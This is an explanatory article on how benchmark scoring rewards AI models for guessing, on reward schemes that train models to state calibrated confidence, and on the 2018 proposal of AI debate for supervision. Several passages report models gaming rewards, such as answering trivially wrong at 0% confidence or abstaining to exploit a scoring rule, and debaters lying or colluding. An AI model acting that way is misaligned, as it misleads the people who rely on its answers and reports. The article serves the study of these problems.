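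*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same gap in four older tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It also points out that the incentive to guess is stronger in multiple choice. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, whereas on an open question a model needs at least some knowledge for guessing to raise its score.

OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how little accuracy a model may gain by answering nearly everything. Kalai and colleagues give these figures on OpenAI's website:

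| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. When the GPT-5 model answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Deducting just over 0.04 points per error would be enough to reverse their order. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table can't show exactly what guessing added, but it does show that a ranking by accuracy hides the difference in errors.

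OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* separates wrong answers from questions not attempted and describes the ideal as many right answers with few wrong ones, so the test was not meant to produce such a ranking. In its early results, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model notice that it doesn't know something. If so, noticing is not enough to make a model abstain, because o4-mini also reasons before it answers.

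### A penalty set by the required confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold $t$ and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t$ = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint prints 2 by mistake). An answer with a 60% chance of being right is now worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, where ordinary scoring would give it +0.6. At 80% the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should still give it.

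The three models from the 100-question example all get 60 answers right, so a test of accuracy can't tell them apart. If they follow the instruction using their own confidence figures, the penalties separate them:

| | No penalty ($t$ = 0) | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (60% on every answer) | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Model B (90% or 30%) | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Model C (99% or 70%) | 60 | 20 | 30 |

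Model C falls behind Model B at the middle threshold because its inflated 70% makes it answer 50 doubtful questions that Model B declines.

Exams have long deducted points for errors, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that test writers should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and that existing popular tests should adopt this practice. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can't adjust its caution to it, and the best-scoring model will be the one whose caution happens to match. If it is stated, one model can score best whatever the penalty.

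Their *Nature* version includes a trial on SimpleQA with four models from 2025. It compared each model's usual results with its results under a simple precaution, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The scores below are averages per question, first without and then with the precaution.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
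|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would adopt the precaution based on the net score but reject it based on accuracy alone. Even without the precaution, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18.

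Kalai and colleagues also report that open rubrics favour the precaution when errors carry no penalty. That result is weaker than it sounds, because in this condition they tested a different precaution, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered far too often.

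### Where models stood in autumn 2026

The most prominent test that now deducts points for errors is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, which the model answers without a search tool (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state a numerical penalty. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

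The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are abstentions and partly right answers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions. The hallucination rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

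Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, had these leaders at the start of November 2026:

| | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting per model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | – |

| | Lowest | Second lowest | Third lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
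| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong, which is more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore leads when errors aren't penalised, but Carbon overtakes it when each error loses a point. If each error lost three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, assuming neither changed its answers. Argon makes even fewer errors for each question it can't answer, but since it isn't among the top three on net score, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

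A model's accuracy on this test is separate from its ability to decline questions it can't answer. When the test first appeared, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Kalai and colleagues give a reason why declining correctly might be easier for a small model. A model that can't read Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, but one that can read a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

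Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, prompts models for a confidence figure and reports calibration error next to accuracy. But the accuracy score still gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model can rank highly with poor calibration. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

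### Would different scoring change the models?

A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, and net scores can still rank it highly. This is a real weakness, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Such a model would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. The most cautious of those still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. The threshold rule does penalise needless caution, because a model that declines an answer it is 90% sure of gives up points. But on a test so hard that nearly every answer falls below the threshold, declining nearly everything is the right policy, and the score will be a poor measure of what the model knows. To avoid this, *KARL* (2026) uses a reliability score that gives more weight to errors as a model answers more questions, and more weight to the number of right answers as it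 declines more. Publishing accuracy and errors side by side would serve much the same purpose and be easier to understand.

Users may also prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal. A chatbot that declined half of its users' questions, the share that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined on SimpleQA, might well lose users to one that always answered, and changing how tests are scored would not prevent that. But a model can usually do something other than refuse outright. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question, and a model with a search tool can look the answer up. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure models without such help, so their abstention rates probably overstate how often a user would get no answer.

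No single confidence threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift, where guessing too high is also far worse than guessing too low. They propose stating the threshold each time, which works in a test. But real users almost never write "answer only if you are 75% sure", and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) leaves the rule unstated. It tests products that answer from a collection of documents and deducts 4 points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. This shows how cautious the products are as sold. A buyer would want to know both whether a model can adjust its caution when told the stakes and how cautious it is when nobody mentions them.

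The hardest objection to answer is that changing how tests are scored may not change training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that changing a test directly affects the training reward only where developers also train on that test, as they do with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In RL on its answers, a reply without the matching number gets no reward, so "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. Other tests can influence training only indirectly, but Kalai and colleagues say this influence is still strong because developers use test scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods.

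Artificial Analysis has in effect been trying this out in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a revision that dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 still took first place in the index in April 2026 with a hallucination rate of 86%, so strength on other tests could easily make up for guessing. Version 5.0 gives 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*).

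Those weights do discourage wild guesses. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 28. Turning one abstention into a right answer would raise its index by about 0.06 points, and turning it into a wrong one would lower it by about 0.125. So a guess raises the index on average only if its chance of being right is above roughly 67%. But these amounts are tiny, and a developer could raise the index far more by improving the model's coding.

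Google's models became much less prone to guessing over this period, with hallucination rates falling from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The new version of the test seems to explain little of that fall, because the questions it dropped were probably mostly ones that models already got right, and the hallucination rate ignores right answers. It is unclear whether the leaderboard contributed. In 2025, when accuracy still dominated the rankings, OpenAI had already produced a model that declined to answer half the questions in SimpleQA, so developers can evidently train models to abstain before tests reward it.

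## Rewarding a model for stating the right confidence

Developers can train a model's confidence directly, without waiting for tests to change, by requiring it to state a probability with each answer and making its reward depend on how well that probability fits the outcome.

### GPT-3 learns to state percentages

As far as Lin and colleagues knew, their model was the first to express in words a calibrated confidence in its own answers. They tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, where its strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not help it.

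Lin and colleagues wrote 21 types of problem and divided them into subtypes by number of digits and number format. They then measured how often GPT-3 solved each subtype and used that share as a label. If it solved 19% of a subtype, all its answers there, right or wrong, went into the training set with "Confidence: 19%". GPT-3 learned to write a percentage after its answer from about 10,000 such examples. Lin and colleagues admit that the labels were crude. Even a problem as easy as 10 × 10 could get a low figure, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

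The training problems involved addition or subtraction, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 21%. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Median accuracy there was 65%, so GPT-3 had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. It remained underconfident, but its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, compared with 0.37 for its token probabilities and 0.34 for a fixed confidence for every answer. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better than the fixed confidence, and the token probabilities did better than both.

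Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had information about its likely errors and only needed to learn how to report it. The choice of labels mattered little, and arbitrary ones such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than "low" and "high".

Here the model imitates labels that someone has worked out in advance. Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would be more principled, but OpenAI's software made imitation easier.

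### A reward that favours honest confidence

Researchers at MIT later took the RL route. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduce Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, describes its doubts about that answer and finally states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A grader checks the answer, and the reward is

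$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the whole reward in ordinary RL on checkable answers. The second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 10% loses 0.01, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

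The subtracted square is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier example, where answer X is right 60% of the time and Y 40%, giving X at 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, X at 100% earns 0.20, and Y at 40% earns 0.16. Ordinary RL would give X an average reward of 0.60 whatever confidence the model stated.

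The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to write empty or trivial answers and its accuracy fell to zero. The bonus for a right answer must also be large enough. With a bonus of only half a point, an answer with an honest confidence of $p$ would score $0.5p - p(1-p)$ on average. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence would again score higher.

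Not every penalty that favours honest probabilities can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, adds $\ln q$ to the reward when the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. An honest answer then earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At 50% this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas an answer known to be wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0. The deliberate mistake beats every honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A bigger bonus would narrow that range but never close it, because for very unlikely answers the average logarithmic penalty always outweighs the average bonus.

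Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game. The model saw at most five draws from five options of unknown probability, and could either predict the next draw or write −1 with confidence 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to write −1 almost every time, whereas with the Brier score it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The problem may be rarer in practice, since the model trained with the logarithmic score kept answering factual questions, with an accuracy of 59.5% against 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score.

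Under either score, $c$ records what the grader accepts, which can differ from the truth. Asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and the training reward required an exact match. A model trained this way learns to predict the grader's verdict, so its confidence can only be as reliable as the grading.

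### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematical problems. For comparison, they also trained the base model on each set of questions with ordinary RL. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary RL first and RLCR second.

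| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Mathematics | three mathematics sets | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.60 |

The claim that RLCR reduces calibration error by "up to 90%" most likely refers to the first row, where the error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, a drop of 92%. That figure applies to the kind of question used in training, and it doesn't mean that the model made fewer mistakes. On the six unfamiliar sets, calibration error fell by about half, which is still a real gain because ordinary RL on HotpotQA had raised it above the base model's 0.40.

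One question was who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model trained with ordinary RL named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote that he was not a well-known figure in the field. The right answer was Annick Bricaud, so both models were wrong, but the RLCR model's low confidence marked its answer as doubtful.

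The RLCR model's calibration error varied widely across the six sets. It was only 0.06 on TriviaQA, but 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where the model got 91% of the questions right, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. Ordinary RL had an error of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because its model stated 85% to 100% confidence in everything and the questions happened to be easy. The RLCR model's error must come almost entirely from too little confidence on CommonsenseQA, and mostly from too much on SimpleQA. Its average confidence was therefore probably around 60% on CommonsenseQA and 45% on SimpleQA, a small difference given that its accuracy differed by 79 percentage points.

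The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its doubts in writing. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer could therefore leave out the analysis and keep most of the benefit, while shortening the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

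Two other remedies did less well overall. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). But it did somewhat worse on unfamiliar datasets, and a second large model is expensive to train and run. Rewarding the model with half a point for "I don't know" left the error on HotpotQA at 0.31, probably because this reward trains a model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

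Stated confidence can also improve a model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question five times, giving 1932 twice at 80% confidence and 1934 three times at 40%. A majority vote picks 1934, but if each vote counts in proportion to its confidence, 1932 wins by 1.6 to 1.2. Over seven sets of questions, this weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote, a vote weighted by token probabilities, or the single most confident answer.

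However, the confidences are not always consistent with each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to a question, the probabilities it assigns them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was treating contradictory answers as likely at the same time.

### Separate rewards and better targets

In this kind of RL, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training makes the whole text of those that score above the group's average more likely. RLCR's combined reward can therefore reinforce faulty reasoning along with a better confidence estimate. Suppose every attempt at a hard problem fails, but one states 20% confidence and loses 0.04 while the others state 80% and lose 0.64. Training makes the first response more likely, including its faulty reasoning.

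*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training for accuracy and training for calibration can require conflicting changes to a model's parameters, and proposes a method called DCPO to separate the two. According to Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) of Cohere Labs, who present their own method in *CALIBER*, DCPO applies each reward, for correctness or for calibration, only to the tokens it concerns. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports much better calibration with no loss in reasoning.

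The conflict is compatible with the derivation of RLCR's reward, because the derivation shows which response earns the most and the conflict concerns how training reaches that response. It seems to have done little harm in Damani and colleagues' experiments, since RLCR's accuracy on familiar questions stayed within a percentage point of ordinary RL's. They also tried a form of separation, taking a model that had finished ordinary RL and rewarding only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08 and the AUROC only 0.53, so learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other.

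CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, has a model state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has written an answer, with a different target each time. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one. Afterwards, it can judge the particular answer it has written. If six of ten attempts at a question succeed, the target for the first confidence is 0.6 in all ten, while the target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other four.

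They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared several methods under the same conditions. These are the calibration errors of the final figure:

| | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
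| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lower error in every row. In mathematics its advantage almost disappeared at the larger size, where RLCR was slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (an AUROC of 0.807 against 0.797). The mathematics figures make every method look better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which stage of each training run to report, which they did not do for the other three sets.

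To check that matching each figure to its target mattered, the researchers swapped the targets, training the first figure on the single outcome and the second on the success rate. The swap raised the calibration error on all three unfamiliar sets at both model sizes. In mathematics, it raised the larger model's error but slightly lowered the smaller one's. In the same comparison, a simplified version of another method, which asks for confidence only before the reasoning, gave a result like Model A's in the 100-question example. On the 30-billion-parameter model in mathematics, it had a calibration error of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

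A different proposal replaces the right-or-wrong outcome with a measure of how much a model's answers vary. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) first sample several answers to each training question and calculate an entropy from how similar their meanings are. They then use graded answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each entropy into an estimated chance of error. Finally, they use RL to reward the model for stating an uncertainty close to that estimate. The answers stay fixed throughout, so training can't make them worse. The trained model can state its uncertainty in one run, without repeated sampling.

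On trivia and search questions, training with entropy targets gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a calibration error of 7.2%, against 15.7% with a reward based on the Brier score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the errors were 3.15% and 33.28%. The AUROCs were nearly equal, so entropy targets brought the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but both methods separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. The Brier version was also not quite RLCR, because its answers were fixed and it gave no bonus for being right. Entropy targets still have the problem of consistent mistakes, because the reward trains the model to state a low chance of error whenever the sampled answers agree, even if they are wrong.

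### Models that rarely state low confidence

RL can reinforce only responses that a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each question from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidences clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

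They show that this clustering slows learning. The push that training gives to a confidence value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that value, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the model's current average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the remaining one. Stating 30% would earn far more, but the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model stated each figure half the time, the push would be about 0.106, some 25 times as strong.

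When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. Training shifted the model's confidence among a few values it often gave until the average roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier benchmark Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues' figures for CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA imply a similarly narrow range of confidence.

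The seriousness of this problem seems to depend on the starting model. Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B used the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA, and its AUROC was well above that of ordinary RL. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the benefit on HotpotQA was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.53 for ordinary RL, and the calibration error was still 0.23. But on the unfamiliar datasets, the same model's AUROC was 0.71 against 0.62, so RLCR can improve discrimination even when training starts from Qwen3-8B.

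Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of imitation before RL, much as Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 60%, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target, so the model practises using the whole scale. From wrong responses, it learns only the confidence, not the reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five RL methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

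This kind of preparation can have odd side effects. Before RL on mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 examples of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, analysing doubtful steps. The trained model's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A short instruction in the prompt not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

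### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Better confidence figures do not reveal what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* with ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered at once, without reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency measured how far it concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong:

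$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ the number of options. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Yax and colleagues trained the models to predict their accuracy before answering, using a small added readout like the one in Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) experiments. The test questions covered topics absent from the training set. Before training, the percentages the models wrote barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the readout's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. The change from written percentages to a readout may account for part of that rise, but it does not affect the comparisons between trained models.

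In those comparisons, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on arithmetic was more closely correlated with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions, it was more closely correlated with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The likely reason is that the arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas the medical test covered separate specialities, such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency there too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data, though the relationship was only moderate (a correlation of 0.49).

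The trained models therefore overestimated their accuracy most on questions they consistently got wrong. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing at random among four options, although its true accuracy was often close to zero.

Yax and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two kinds of self-knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's own state and is available for any question, so a model learns to use it early in training. Tracking accuracy develops later and resembles what an outside observer could learn by watching which sorts of problem the model does well or badly on, so it helps only on similar problems. People may also rely on consistency, since Yax and colleagues cite an experiment in which human confidence in perceptual judgements followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

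If this holds more widely, confidence training misses much the same errors as semantic entropy, at least on questions unlike the training data. Training on actual outcomes isn't enough to prevent this, since these models were trained on their true accuracy and still relied on consistency.

The experiment does not settle the matter for RLCR or CALIBER, because its models were small, answered without reasoning and learned from direct targets instead of RL. Unlike a model that answers at once, one that reasons step by step might find that two methods give different results. CALIBER's results suggest that reasoning helps a little. On unfamiliar sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the first and second figures when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. Those shifts are in the right direction, but they are too small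 to turn high confidence in a wrong answer into clearly low confidence. Developers would probably need graded questions close to a particular misconception to make a model less confident in it, and they could use those questions to teach the model the right answer instead.

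## The 2018 proposal to have two AIs debate before a human

Training a model to state its confidence requires someone who can grade its answers. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, addresses tasks where nobody can. It starts with tasks a human supervisor can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, which a model can learn by imitation. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can see which of two attempts is better, and RL from human feedback requires only that judgement. On harder tasks, the supervisor may not see what is wrong with a bad answer. A second model could point out the flaw, but the supervisor may not be able to tell whether the criticism is fair, so another model has to criticise the criticism, and so on.

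Debate follows that chain of arguments and replies to its end, much like a game of Go. An amateur can't judge an isolated move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any amateur. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two finish the game, the amateur only has to count the points to see who won.

### The rules

The simplest version has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and works like this:

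1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Rewarding both debaters for honesty, rather than making them compete, would require a definition of honesty that a program could apply, and nobody has one. Two debaters who both gained by agreeing could also back up each other's lies.

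The debaters learn by self-play, the method behind AlphaZero. One model plays both sides, and training reinforces whatever helped a side to win. Neither side can get far ahead, because any improvement in one also makes the other a harder opponent. Training takes more debates than people can read, so a separate model learns to predict human verdicts and judges most of them. Once trained, the debating model can stop after rule 2 and give the answer it would have had to defend, so the user doesn't need to read a debate.

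This differs from a school debate or a trial in two ways. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither is forced to lie. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, so a short exchange can decide a long argument.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call this an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

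### Alaska or Bali

The proposal's example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, so most of what matters never comes up, such as Bali's beaches or the option of Hawaii. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska, and would lose. One path can be enough because each debater picks the line of argument it expects to do best with, so if Alice loses on her best line, she would have lost on the others too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds another branch, in which Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob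 replies that the judge prefers heat to cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. A strong debater in Alice's position would foresee that reply and avoid this line, but a weak one might miss her best argument, in which case her loss would be little evidence against Alaska.

In an online discussion of OpenAI's paper, one reader asked why Alice would bring up the passport if she knew Bob's reply. Irving replied that the example was "overly simple". If honesty is the best strategy, two strong debaters should give the same true answer at the start and have nothing to argue about. He thought more study was needed on whether they might also settle on a shared answer that is slightly wrong.

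### Checking 1,024 numbers by looking at one

Debate can reduce some questions to much smaller ones. Suppose a list of 1,024 payments adds up to 51,300, but Alice claims the total is 51,400. The judge can look up any payment but has no time to add them all. Bob says Alice is wrong.

Alice now has to state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 51,400. Since the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. Bob names a half with a false subtotal, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one payment is left.

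| Step | Payments in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 51,400 | 51,300 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,700 | 25,600 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,900 | 12,800 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,500 | 6,400 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 2 | 190 | 90 |
| 10 | 1 | 147 | 47 |

The judge looks up the one remaining payment and finds that it is 47, not 147 as Alice claimed, so Alice loses. She could have spread the extra 100 over many payments, but that would only have given Bob more false subtotals to choose from. If her total had been right, she could have given true subtotals throughout, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he named. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number. A list of about a million payments would take only 20 additions and one lookup.

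Irving, Christiano and Amodei use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, with the judge testing a single number at the end. It also works for a simulation, where Alice gives the state at the halfway point and Bob says which half contains the mistake. The simulation must not involve chance, because Alice could then pick random events that are each plausible but together lead to a very improbable result, and no single step would look wrong.

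Computer scientists had already used halving to check calculations that a client runs on other people's computers. *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchains, describes a method by Canetti and colleagues in which two servers do the same calculation and, if they disagree, use halving to narrow down the dispute. The client gets the right result as long as one server is honest. In debate, there is no guarantee that either AI is honest, so the reward for winning has to motivate them to expose lies.

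The example makes Bob's job look easier than it is. He must know the true subtotals to name the false half each time. If he knows only that the total is wrong, and the whole error is in one payment, he has to guess at every step and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that payment.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theoretical result compares what a judge can settle alone with what it can settle after a debate. The judge in this result is a computer program instead of a human. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

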